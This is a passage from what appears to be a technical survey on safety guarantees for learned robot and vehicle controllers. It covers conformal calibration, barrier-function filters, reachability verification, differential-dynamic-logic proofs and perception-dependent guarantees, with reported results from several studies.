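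The filter runs without a model of the physics, but the proof needs one because its second condition refers to the next state. The systems are also small. The networks had 2,560 parameters and three to six inputs, counting state and action together. The arm's state has only four dimensions, which a grid can still handle, so exact verification has not yet reached the problems that require learned value functions.

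### Statistical guarantees in 10 and 18 dimensions

Conformal prediction, the method from the first section that turns past errors into a bound, can be applied to larger systems. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) applies it to a simulated system with a ten-dimensional state, in which one car has to overtake another while a third approaches.

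To measure how much the learned V overestimates safety, they first run the learned fallback controller from each of 10,000 calibration states and compare the margin it achieves with the margin V predicted. Conformal prediction turns the overestimates into a single correction, which the filter subtracts from V before deciding whether to switch. But the corrected filter switches earlier, so the car visits different states from those in the calibration data, and the guarantee may fail. They therefore also run complete journeys with the finished filter and count the collisions and departures from the road.

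The car failed in 46% of 50 trials without a filter. It failed in 2% to 22% with a filter that used one of five separately trained value functions, and in 4% with a filter that combined all five. The combined filter's two failures in 50 trials are good evidence that it reduces failures but weak evidence that it makes the car safe, since we can be 99% confident only that the failure rate is below about 16%.

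The value function that failed in 22% of trials had the largest correction, so its filter intervened earliest. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that switching early put the fallback controller in situations it had never trained on. A larger margin helps the cart because its brakes work at any distance from the wall, but it can make a system less safe when the fallback is a learned component.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) certifies a filter for a car that meets a person crossing the road. Seven of the filter's 18 state dimensions describe positions and motion. The other 11 are the car's estimates of whether the person is walking or riding a Segway and which of nine places the person is heading for. These estimates let the filter rule out movements that seem unlikely instead of allowing for everything a person could do. In 1,000 trials against a simulated person trained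 to cause collisions, the car stayed safe in 94.3% and completed its journey in 99.8%. With a learned filter that lacked the estimates, it stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its journey in 37.6%.

For the certificate, Hu simulated 20,000 ten-second encounters, starting from states that the filter classified as safe with a small extra margin. The car failed in 438. This certifies a safety rate of at least 97.34%, with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 that the certificate is wrong. Hu then trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the car's estimates would be reliable, and repeated the test using only starting states that passed the classifier. The car failed in 107 encounters, which certifies a safety rate of at least 99.21% at the same confidence.

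The classifier rejects about 5% of starting states. In those states, the car has to hand control to a human driver or use a more cautious filter, and the certificate doesn't cover what happens next. Where the certificate applies, it allows up to about one failure in 127 encounters, and it holds only for people who behave like the simulated person. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause fewer failures, which is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

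### Barrier filters on vision-language-action models

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and produces movements for a robot arm. Nobody can compute a value function that covers the robot's whole surroundings, but a barrier function only has to describe the arm and the things it might hit.

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind called AEGIS. A separate vision-language model identifies the one obstacle in the scene most likely to be in the way. AEGIS locates it with depth cameras, fits the smallest ellipsoid around the measured points, and places another ellipsoid around the robot's hand. The barrier function is based on the distance between the two ellipsoids. Distance failed for the cart but works here because the filter controls the hand's velocity, not its acceleration.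 With their gain of 10, a hand 5 cm from the obstacle may approach it at up to 0.5 m/s. Each correction takes about a third of a millisecond.

The AEGIS paper proves that the robot's hand never touches the obstacle if one ellipsoid fully encloses the hand and another fully encloses the obstacle. The theorem doesn't cover the rest of the arm or other objects. AEGIS can also violate the assumption that the obstacle is fully enclosed, because it discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre to remove stray measurements. If some of those points belong to the obstacle, part of it may stick out of the ellipsoid.

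To test the AEGIS filter, Hu and colleagues made SafeLIBERO, a set of 1,600 simulated episodes in which everyday objects stand near the target or in the robot arm's path. When the hand could move but not rotate, the model π0.5 avoided collisions in 18.7% of episodes without the filter and 77.9% with it. When the hand could also rotate, the figures were 17.1% and 68.9%. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to errors in perceiving the obstacle and to parts of the arm that the filter does not protect.

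*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extends the protection to the whole arm and anything it holds. The method divides the space around the robot into small cubes, marks those that contain an obstacle, and solves *Poisson's equation* in the free space. The solution is a smooth function that is 0 on every obstacle's surface and positive elsewhere. In one dimension, for example, the function for a corridor 2 m wide could be y(2 − y), where y is the distance from one wall. It is 0 at both walls and 1 in the middle. Because the grid covers physical space, it has three dimensions however many joints the arm has, which avoids the exponential growth of Hamilton–Jacobi grids.

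The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm's surface. To protect the surface between them, it enlarges every obstacle by the spacing of the points. When the arm picks something up, the filter adds points around a volume that encloses the object. Wilkinson and colleagues prove that neither the arm nor the object will then hit anything, on several assumptions:

- The map contains every obstacle.
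- The held object does not slip out of its enclosing volume.
- The arm and the object start clear of obstacles.
- The motors follow the commanded velocities closely.

The theory also places no limit on those velocities. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a fast-moving obstacle could require the arm to move faster than it can. This is the same problem as a rule that requires more braking than the cart can produce.

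Both filters ran on SafeLIBERO with stricter collision detection, and AEGIS received the correct obstacle so that it did not have to identify one.

| Filter on π0.5 | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without points on the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
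| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS, but the two completed about the same share of tasks safely. VLPSA's stricter filter sometimes pushes the arm off the model's path or prevents it from reaching an object that the model keeps directing it to grasp. In the tasks that varied the target object, VLPSA reduced completion from 49.5% to 39.0% but raised safe completion from 20.8% to 38.2%.

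Wilkinson and colleagues trace the collisions in the other 8.8% of episodes to failures of the theorem's assumptions, so the collisions do not contradict it. Some obstacles were never in view, some held objects slipped, and contact with the simulator's simplified shapes sometimes stopped the arm from following its commands. These failures occurred even though the simulated sensors had no noise.

VLPSA was also tested on a real arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. The arm twice picked up a banana and put it in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and the barrier function stayed positive throughout. But the filter computes that function from its own map, so the value could stay positive even if the arm hit something the sensors had missed.

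## Proving that a learned controller stays within safe limits

The filters in the last two sections correct a learned component while it runs, which sometimes interferes with the task. If the controller is a small neural network, engineers can instead try to prove before deployment that it never outputs an action that needs correcting. If the proof succeeds, the machine can run without a monitor or a fallback controller, which is most useful where there is no obvious fallback.

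A safety proof for a learned controller has to cover both the network and the machine it controls. The verifiers in the third section prove that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a region. But a controller's output moves the machine, and the machine's new state becomes the controller's next input, which engineers call a *closed loop*. One method computes reachable sets for the network and the machine together over a fixed time. Another proves which commands keep the machine safe forever, then checks that the network gives only those commands.

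### Errors that grow with every step

A program computes reachable sets for a closed loop by starting with a set of possible states and bounding the commands that the network could give in any of them. It then calculates which states the machine could reach before the next command, and repeats the process from the resulting set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe for the time covered.

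Each computed set of reachable states is an over-approximation, and the next step starts from it, so the error can grow. Suppose a position x lies between −1 and 1, and at each step the controller moves it by u = −0.5x. The new position is x + u = 0.5x, so the true range halves at every step, and after ten steps x is within 0.001 of 0. Interval arithmetic treats x and u as independent, so it adds the range −0.5 to 0.5 for u to the range −1 to 1 for x and gets −1.5 to 1.5. The computed range grows by half at every step, and after ten steps it runs from about −58 to 58.

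Practical tools track this dependence. CROWN-Reach, for example, bounds the network with straight lines, describes the physics with polynomials plus a margin of error, and combines the two into one expression. The remaining errors are much smaller, but they can still compound. If each step made the set 1% too wide, it would be 1.6 times its true width after 50 steps and 145 times after 500.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

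ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems, has a category for neural network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest results, in which four tools attempted twelve benchmarks. These include:

| Benchmark | Time covered | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 50 | Proved by all four tools |
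| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 5 s | 50 | Proved by two tools |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 6 s | 30 | Proved by two tools |
| Airplane staying level | 2 s | 20 | Refuted by three tools |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 40 | Proved only for a smaller starting set |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 10 s | 500 | Proved only for a smaller starting set |

Several benchmarks have more than one version, so there are 23 properties to check. Together, the tools proved 14 and refuted seven, leaving only the docking and pole-balancing properties undecided. Eight of the 23 concern advice to a pilot on avoiding another aircraft. The specification for these eight covers every way the pilot might respond, but the tools assumed a single response at each step, either the middle one or the worst.

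The pole-balancing controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent steps make the computed sets too large. One tool, CORA, succeeded once each of the four starting variables was limited to 40% of its original range, which leaves under 3% of the original set of starting states.

In the docking benchmark, the spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set computed by CORA "explodes over time". The starting set also leaves little margin, because a spacecraft that starts in the corner nearest the target may already be moving at 98% of the limit. After halving the range of starting velocities, JuliaReach proved that the spacecraft stays within the limit.

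Splitting the starting set reduces the over-approximation but multiplies the computation. For the quadrotor, which has twelve state variables, CROWN-Reach split the set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds. Changing how the controller is trained can help more than splitting. The obstacle benchmark includes a second controller trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified it in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for the standard controller.

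The result can also depend on how the tool models the controller's timing. In a pendulum benchmark, the controller acts every 0.05 seconds and holds its command in between. Three tools proved that the controller meets its specification. The fourth, immrax, modeled the controller as acting continuously and found that it violates the specification. Both results can be correct because they describe different systems.

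The networks were small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the tools settled almost exactly the same questions, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

### A proof with no time limit

A proof that a controller is safe for five seconds does not show that it is safe for an hour's drive. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, presents VerSAILLE, a method for proving safety with no time limit. It starts with a *control envelope*, a rule that allows many different commands in each state, and a proof that any controller following the rule stays safe forever.

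Engineers write this proof in *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for programs that mix decisions with continuous motion. KeYmaera X, a program for building such proofs, checks every step. Teuber and colleagues use a car following another car as their main example. The theorem has this form:

start → [(choose an allowed acceleration; let the cars move for at most T seconds)\*] gap > 0

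The star means the program in round brackets repeats any number of times. The square brackets mean the gap is positive after every possible run. Each period of motion can end at any moment up to T, so the theorem also covers the time between decisions.

The car in front drives at a constant speed, so the following car is in the same position as the cart approaching a wall in the second section. Let p be the gap, v the speed at which it is closing, and a the following car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The car can brake at up to B. The invariant set contains every state in which p is positive and at least v²/2B. The envelope always allows full braking, and it allows another acceleration if

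p > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2B

This is essentially the rule that the cart's monitor enforced. It ensures that the car can still stop in time at the next decision, but it doesn't rule out a collision before then. In the example, T is 0.1 and B is 100. If the units are metres and seconds, that B is about ten times the braking power of a real car. Suppose the gap is 0.206, the car is closing at 5, and it brakes at 60. After 0.1 seconds the gap is 0.006 and growing, and the inequality holds. But after 0.083 seconds the gap was −0.002, so the cars had already collided. The envelope therefore also requires the gap to stay positive if the car stops closing partway through a step.

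### Turning the proof into a question about the network

The tool *ModelPlex* uses the envelope to derive a formula that is true exactly when the envelope allows a given command in a given state. VerSAILLE then uses a network verifier to check whether the network's command makes the formula false for any state in the invariant set. If there is no such state, the envelope's guarantee also applies to the network. The verifier doesn't have to predict any motion, because the proof in KeYmaera X already covers it.

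For example, suppose the gap is 5 and the car is closing at 25. It needs 25²/200 = 3.125 to stop, so the state is in the invariant set. If the car coasts for 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks to 2.5 and the car can no longer stop in time. Solving the inequality shows that it has to brake harder than about 21.6. A network that outputs gentler braking here fails the check, even if its outputs are safe in every other state.

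Ordinary network verifiers can't answer the question directly, because they accept only linear conditions and this one contains squares. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which encloses each curve between straight lines and divides the problem into linear questions, 20 in this case. When the verifier finds a possible counterexample, Mosaic identifies the surrounding region in which every ReLU stays on the same side of its bend. The network is a weighted sum there, so a logic solver can check the exact curved condition. Mosaic is sound and complete for ReLU networks, but *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) points out that such guarantees assume exact real numbers and leave out rounding errors.

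Teuber and colleagues trained a car-following network with 256 ReLUs and found that it gave unsafe commands for about 3% of its inputs. One unsafe region surrounded the state in the example, and a simulated run through that region ended in a crash. They then retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the practice runs inside the unsafe regions. Their program proved in 124 seconds that the new network was safe everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 and low relative speeds. An emergency brake can cover this small region, so the wrapper doesn't have to guard the whole state space.

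Only one of the four finite-time tools also tried on this task, NNV, proved anything. It took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds from 0.009% of the states. The comparison favours VerSAILLE because the task has simple physics and a huge range of starting states. ARCH-COMP's cruise-control benchmark has narrow starting ranges and includes air drag and a lead car that slows down. The tools tested there needed 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

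### Unsafe advice in collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues ran their largest test on networks trained to give climb and descent advice for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing. Each network has 270 ReLUs and handles one possible previous piece of advice. The advice must keep two aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Teuber and colleagues reused an earlier team's proof of which advice is safe.

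The study checked eight networks for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level, over its full range of heights, speeds and times. It ignored "clear of conflict" messages, as the earlier proof had. The two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" advisories were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. Listing all their unsafe regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network and produced 5,259 to 49,428 regions. These counts don't measure how likely bad advice is, since a region can be tiny.

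In one case, the previous advice was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network's next advice was to descend, and the aircraft came too close six seconds later. The encounter began in the invariant set, so safe advice was available. When the other aircraft was also climbing or descending, a partial search found dangerous advice even from the two networks that were safe in level flight.

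Testing can miss failures that occur only in rare conditions. Teuber and colleagues trained an airship controller to avoid obstacles in random wind, and it flew 30,000 time steps without a crash. The verifier then found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. The dangerous sequences of gusts were possible but so unlikely that the random wind had hardly ever produced them.

### One formula for proof, monitor and shield

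A network that fails verification can still run behind a wrapper, which can use ModelPlex's formula to check the network's actions. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses one formula both to verify a network and to check its actions in simulated highway driving. The network chooses whether the car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates.

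Their envelope makes weaker assumptions than the car-following example. The car in front may brake or accelerate at any time, while the following car may react late and brake less strongly. Suppose both travel at 30 m/s, the front car can brake at 5 m/s², and the following car can be relied on to brake at only 4 m/s². If both brake immediately, the front car stops after 90 m and the following car after 112.5 m, so the gap between them must be more than 22.5 m. If the following car might hold its speed for a second before braking, the gap must be more than 52.5 m.

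The verifier found 14,917 unsafe regions in the first network. Prebet and colleagues then ran the network 1,000 times from states in which a crash was avoidable, with the front car braking hard, and it crashed 996 times. The simulated traffic had rarely braked that hard in training. The researchers repeated the test with two wrappers: a monitor that replaced forbidden actions with braking, and a shield that chose the network's highest-scoring action among those the formula allowed. The car never crashed with either wrapper. Both also raised the average driving score from 5.4 to 16.5, because the car earns no more points after a crash.

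The second network was smaller, with 32 ReLUs, and was trained with cars that often braked suddenly. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a hard-braking front car. Yet the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from one point in each region produced 8,713 crashes under hard braking. The test runs don't contradict this, because they show only that crashes are rare from starting states drawn in the same way, and the verifier searched specifically for the exceptions.

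In 221 simulations from the unsafe regions, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which the proof rules out. These crashes happened because the simulator's time steps were too coarse. With finer steps, full braking prevented the crashes, but the network's own choice still caused a crash in almost all of these cases.

The simulator's default controls caused a more serious mismatch. In the written specification, "brake" slows the car, but in the simulator it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15 m/s. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to that car, so Prebet and colleagues changed the setting and trained new networks.

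### Choosing a method

Both methods are limited to small networks. VerSAILLE's largest had 270 ReLUs, and the computation can grow exponentially with network size. In the worst case, its exact check on curved conditions also requires far more computation as the number of inputs grows. Reachability has handled somewhat larger networks and machines with twelve state variables, but only from limited sets of starting states.

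A finite-time proof may be enough for a manoeuvre that ends, such as docking or landing, but a car or an aircraft that operates indefinitely needs an invariant. In principle, reachability can provide one by showing that the system never leaves a chosen set. Teuber and colleagues tried this with NNV on the car-following task. NNV couldn't represent the set's curved boundary, so they had to leave out states near it, where unsafe commands are most common. With some settings, the test then passed a network that they knew to be unsafe.

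The choice of method depends on the physics as much as on the time limit. Reachability tools can work directly with detailed equations, including drag and bounded disturbances. VerSAILLE needs an envelope that someone has already proved safe, and that proof may require a simpler model. Published proofs cover car-following and aircraft encounters, and automated tools can derive some other envelopes. Reachability is more practical for a machine with complicated equations and no known envelope.

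Neither method can make up for a model that leaves out something the machine will encounter. But ModelPlex can also derive a check that a wrapper can run during operation to test whether the surroundings behave as the model assumes. In the highway study, the simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore relaxed the check to test only whether each state was in the invariant set.

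## Guarantees that depend on learned perception

Every motion wrapper described so far depends on having the positions of nearby objects. SARA shield, for example, puts capsules around the body parts that its sensors report and checks that the robot arm can stop before reaching them. If a camera model fails to detect a person, there are no capsules for that person. The checks then pass and the proof is still correct, but the arm can hit the person at full speed.

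As with the cart's monitor, the proof needs a premise about measurement, such as a limit on how far a reported position can be from the true one. When the measurement comes from a camera, whether the premise holds depends on a trained network and on everything the camera might see, so engineers have to support it with data.

### Barrier functions widened for measurement error

The simplest premise is a bound on the perception error. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) builds such a bound into the barrier condition. The velocity-controlled robot in the earlier barrier example could approach an obstacle 0.3 m ahead at up to 0.3 m/s. If its distance estimate can be wrong by up to 0.05 m, the obstacle may be only 0.25 m away, so the speed limit has to be 0.25 m/s.

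For most machines, an error in the estimated state also changes the predicted effect of a command. The general condition is

dh/dt − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|) ≥ −γh

where the filter calculates h and dh/dt from the estimated state, ε is the largest possible error and u is the command. The constants limit how much three quantities can change per unit of error: the part of dh/dt that does not depend on the command (L₁), the term γh (L₂), and the effect of each unit of command (L₃). The subtracted term is at least as large as any discrepancy the error can cause. A command that passes therefore also meets the ordinary barrier condition in the true state, and the system stays in the safe set.

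The theorem also assumes that each measurement could have come from only one state. This assumption fails when a person is hidden behind a pillar, because the camera image would be the same if nobody were there.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested the idea in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) on a Segway that drove at 1 m/s towards a line it must not cross. With an ordinary filter, the position estimated from the camera stayed on the safe side while the Segway crossed the line. With the widened condition, both the estimated position and the Segway stayed on the safe side. The error limit of 0.4 m came from comparing the camera's estimates with more accurate measurements. Some of the constants were the largest values found by sampling states in simulation, so the true values could be larger at states that were not sampled. The fixed error limit that *VISION-SLS* (2026)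 uses for a small wheeled robot contained 99.8% of the errors along its path, so such limits can occasionally fail even in the data that supports them.

### Perception contracts

A single error limit for all situations is stricter than most machines need. If the cart from the second section is 5 m from the wall, a camera estimate of 2 m does no harm, but close to the wall an error of 5 cm can cause a crash.

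A *perception contract* states how accurate the estimate has to be in each situation. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a rule M that gives a set M(x) of acceptable estimates for each true state x. Two conditions must hold for every state in the invariant set R:

- *Conformance:* the perception model's estimate is in M(x), in all the lighting and weather that the contract covers.
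- *Correctness:* whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives, its command keeps the system in R.

Correctness and conformance together give the usual induction argument. Engineers can prove correctness because it involves only the contract, the controller and the physics, and earlier researchers did so for a lane-keeping car. Engineers check conformance on recorded data, since it involves the camera and the network.

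A running system cannot check the contract directly because it has no access to the true state. Miao and colleagues therefore work backwards from the estimate to all the states that could have produced it, and the controller responds to the riskiest of them. For example, if a reading of 30 m could come from a car anywhere between 22 and 35 m ahead, the controller acts as if the gap were 22 m.

Miao and colleagues learn these sets from data, so the sets may leave out the true state. They tested the correction in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios where the original perception models had led to a safety violation. It prevented the violation in 33 scenarios, and those journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 failures to poor conformance. In one of their bad-weather scenes, the detector misses a vehicle altogether.

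### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

An error limit based on data may not hold for an image unlike any in that data. A *novelty monitor* gives each input a score that should be higher for unfamiliar inputs. One common method is to train several networks on the same task and measure how much their answers differ. The wrapper can reject inputs with high scores or leave a larger margin for them.

*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) takes the second approach. The method finds the largest ratio of error to novelty score in the calibration data, then multiplies it by each new input's score to get a margin that replaces the fixed ε in the widened barrier condition. With a ratio of 0.5 m, a score of 0.1 gives a margin of 5 cm and a score of 0.6 gives 30 cm. In simulation, the method kept a small racing car and a four-legged robot safe when their sensor readings were unfamiliar.

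The barrier theorem still applies if the margin exceeds the true error, but there is no proof that it does. The ratio comes from familiar inputs, and errors on unfamiliar ones may grow faster than the score. Yun and Azizan also discard calibration cases with unusual scores, because a near-zero score with a real error would make the ratio very large. This keeps the filter usable but excludes the most dangerous cases from calibration, those in which the network is wrong and the monitor gives no warning.

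### Predicting where a person will be

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, April 2026) combines a statistical error limit with a novelty monitor so that SARA shield can rely on cameras. It also uses a learned prediction of human movement instead of assuming that a person may move at up to 2 m/s in any direction.

1. A vision model locates 13 joints of the person's body in images from two cameras. The system combines the two views into three-dimensional positions and estimates how uncertain each one is.
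2. A second network takes the last 50 frames, which cover two seconds, and predicts the next 10, which cover 0.4 seconds. For each joint in each frame, it gives a position and a standard deviation σ.
3. The system draws a sphere of radius ασ around each predicted position.
4. SARA shield joins the spheres of neighbouring joints into capsules and checks them against the arm's planned motion.

Thumm and colleagues set α using conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a bound. They divide the error for each joint and frame in held-out recordings by the predicted σ, then choose an α that should cover 99.99% of new cases. If α were 5, a wrist with a σ of 2 cm would get a sphere of radius 10 cm, and a partly hidden wrist with a σ of 6 cm would get one of radius 30 cm.

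They tested the method on Human3.6M, a standard collection of recorded human movement.

| Set of possible positions | Median volume (m³) | Volume exceeded by the largest 5% (m³) | Joint positions outside the set | Contacts in simulation | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case motion at 2 m/s | 0.686 | 3.244 | 0.0005% | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, per joint and frame | 0.090 | 0.651 | 0.016% | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
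| Conformal, whole prediction | 0.413 | 6.352 | 0.0001% | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Predicted σ without calibration | 0.011 | 0.174 | 0.68% | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The main method's median volume was 7.6 times smaller than the volume for worst-case motion, which leaves the arm much more room to work. Its miss rate of 0.016% was above the intended 0.01%, possibly because the calibration data came from one person and the test data from another. Thumm and colleagues removed all movements faster than 2 m/s from the tests, so the results do not cover faster movements, such as lunging for a falling object.

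A dangerous failure is a contact that occurs after the shield has declared the motion safe. The hourly bound is a product of three numbers:

900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷

The shield makes 900,000 checks an hour, one every 4 milliseconds. At most 1.3% of predictions have at least one joint outside its sphere. To estimate how often such a miss leads to contact, Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm. Four of these placements led to contact, which implies a probability of at most 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹. They report the final bound with 99.999% confidence.

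The result is just below one in a million per hour, the limit for the reliability level that collaborative robots commonly need. But the random positions extended up to 10 m from the arm, so the simulated person was in the arm's way for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If a worker were in the arm's way for half of every hour and failures rose in proportion, the bound would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, twelve times the limit. In trials with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it, but Thumm and colleagues do not say how many trials they ran.

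The system assumes that exactly one person is present throughout. If it finds nobody in an image, it treats the image as unfamiliar and reuses its previous prediction. This can compensate for a brief failure to detect the person, but it does not protect a second person or someone who has just walked in. The system also reuses its previous prediction for other unfamiliar images, which reduced interruptions by 24%, but the conformal guarantee does not cover reused predictions. Only 2 of the 436 failed predictions were on inputs that the monitor had flagged as unfamiliar.

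### From one step to a whole run

A guarantee for each step can be weak over a whole run. If an error bound holds with 95% probability at each of 100 steps and the misses are independent, the chance that it holds throughout is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Misses often cluster, since a camera dazzled in one frame is usually still dazzled in the next, which makes a run with no misses more likely. But the 95% figure alone does not guarantee any minimum chance of such a run.

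One solution is to require a stronger guarantee at each step. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, explain that to keep the failure probability over T steps to at most α, each step's failure probability can be at most α/T. A 95% guarantee over 100 steps therefore needs a 99.95% guarantee at each step. That requires at least 1,999 calibration runs and usually gives very wide bounds.

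Calibrating on whole runs needs far less data. The engineer records complete runs, keeps the largest error from each, and applies the conformal rule to those values. With 99 runs, there is at least a 95% probability that the 95th smallest value bounds the error at every step of the next run, no matter how the errors within a run depend on one another. As few as 19 runs would be enough for a bound with the same 95% guarantee.

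The drawback is that one large error widens the bound for the entire run. For the "whole prediction" row in the table, Thumm and colleagues took the largest of the 130 scaled errors in each prediction, one for each joint in each frame. The median volume became 4.6 times larger, and the largest sets were bigger than those for worst-case motion. Even this guarantee covers only a single 0.4-second prediction.

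Geng and colleagues reduce the widening by setting separate bounds for different regions of the state space, because perception errors often depend on the state. Images blur at high speed, for example. A reachability program like those in the previous section then computes where the machine could go if every error stays within its bound. This computation is a proof, but the guarantee holds for a run with the chosen probability because the bounds are statistical. For a simulated car climbing a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, these regional bounds gave much smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary only with time.

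### A new site, new lighting or new behaviour

All these conformal guarantees require the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration data. If a factory moves the camera, changes the lighting or gives workers a task that makes them reach past the arm, the theorem no longer applies. The error rate might stay the same or rise sharply.

Small changes matter most when the promised failure rate is tiny. Suppose 1% of the images at a new site show something missing from the calibration data, such as reflective clothing, and the system gets all of them wrong. Its miss rate rises a hundredfold, from 0.01% to about 1%. Engineers can recalibrate at the new site, but they need accurate measurements of people's positions there.

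*Adaptive conformal inference* instead adjusts the bound during operation, widening it after each miss and narrowing it after each success. The share of misses approaches a chosen target over time, even if conditions change. However, that share is an average over the whole period, so all the misses could occur while someone is next to the robot. The method also needs the true value soon after each prediction.

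### Filters inside learned world models

For some tasks, such as carrying a tomato in a dustpan, it is hard to write down the physics or a formula for failure. Researchers can instead train a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers called the *latent state* and predicts how an action will change it. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes filters that use these latent states. A classifier trained on examples decides which latent states count as failures, and reinforcement learning approximates the Hamilton–Jacobi value function, which gives the smallest safety margin the system will reach.

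The value function identifies every state from which the system can still avoid failure, but only if the physics model and the definition of failure are correct and the solution is exact. In these filters, all three are learned approximations. Reachability theory gives the training a sensible objective but does not guarantee that the trained filter is safe.

In *When World Models Lie* (September 2026), Cao and Bansal show how such filters can fail. They trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Two existing filters with built-in error checks failed to react in time, and the car crashed. One check compared several networks' predictions, which were all wrong in similar ways. The other, from Huriot and colleagues, compared two safety estimates that came from the same inaccurate model.

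Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one computed from the next camera image. Recent differences set a radius around the new prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius. They tested the filter on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, their filter rescued about twice as many failing runs as the best alternative.

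Cao and Bansal's theorem limits only how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for their simulated arm, it guarantees with 95% probability that this happens in at most 47% of the steps in a 100-step run. The limit never falls below 30%, however long the run. The theorem doesn't cover errors in the value function or in the classifier that defines failure. They say their method provides no formal safety guarantee.

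Two related filters use visual features from pretrained robot models instead of a world model. They define failure by distances in a simulator, and neither has a formal guarantee. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, August 2026) describes a filter that follows instructions such as "avoid the milk box". In a grasping task, it reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of runs, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai also tested whether eleven vision-language models could recognise failures in images. They kept the simulator's definition because the most accurate model detected only 56.4% of failures. Their second filter, *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, September 2026), works on robots of different shapes. It reduced collisions from 64.1% to 39.8% of runs on robots it had trained on and to 49.8% on new ones.

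A latent state can also leave out an obstacle that is visible in the camera image. Cao and Bansal's comparison of predictions with new images may not reveal the omission, because the obstacle can be missing from both the predicted latent state and the one computed from the new image. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) reports such an omission in a simulated maze, where a filter checks each push on a ball. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of a block, which made the same push safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair.

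Conformal calibration had set this filter to accept at most 2% of dangerous pushes, and in tests it accepted 1.8%. But it accepted 15.3% of the pushes that were dangerous because of the block. The overall guarantee still held because most dangerous pushes were dangerous because of the walls, which the filter handled well. Similarly, a robot can meet a bound on all hazards combined even if it often fails to avoid people.

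A separate network trained only to predict danger did track the block. With the same calibration, its filter accepted 2.9% of the dangerous pushes caused by the block and refused 16% of safe pushes, compared with 30% for the filter that could not detect the block. When a planner chose the pushes, the ball reached 72% of its reachable goals with this type of filter, the same as with no filter, and 39% with the filter that could not detect the block. But the 2% bound does not formally apply to the planner's pushes, because Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random ones.

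## Combining guarantees with each other and with the learned component

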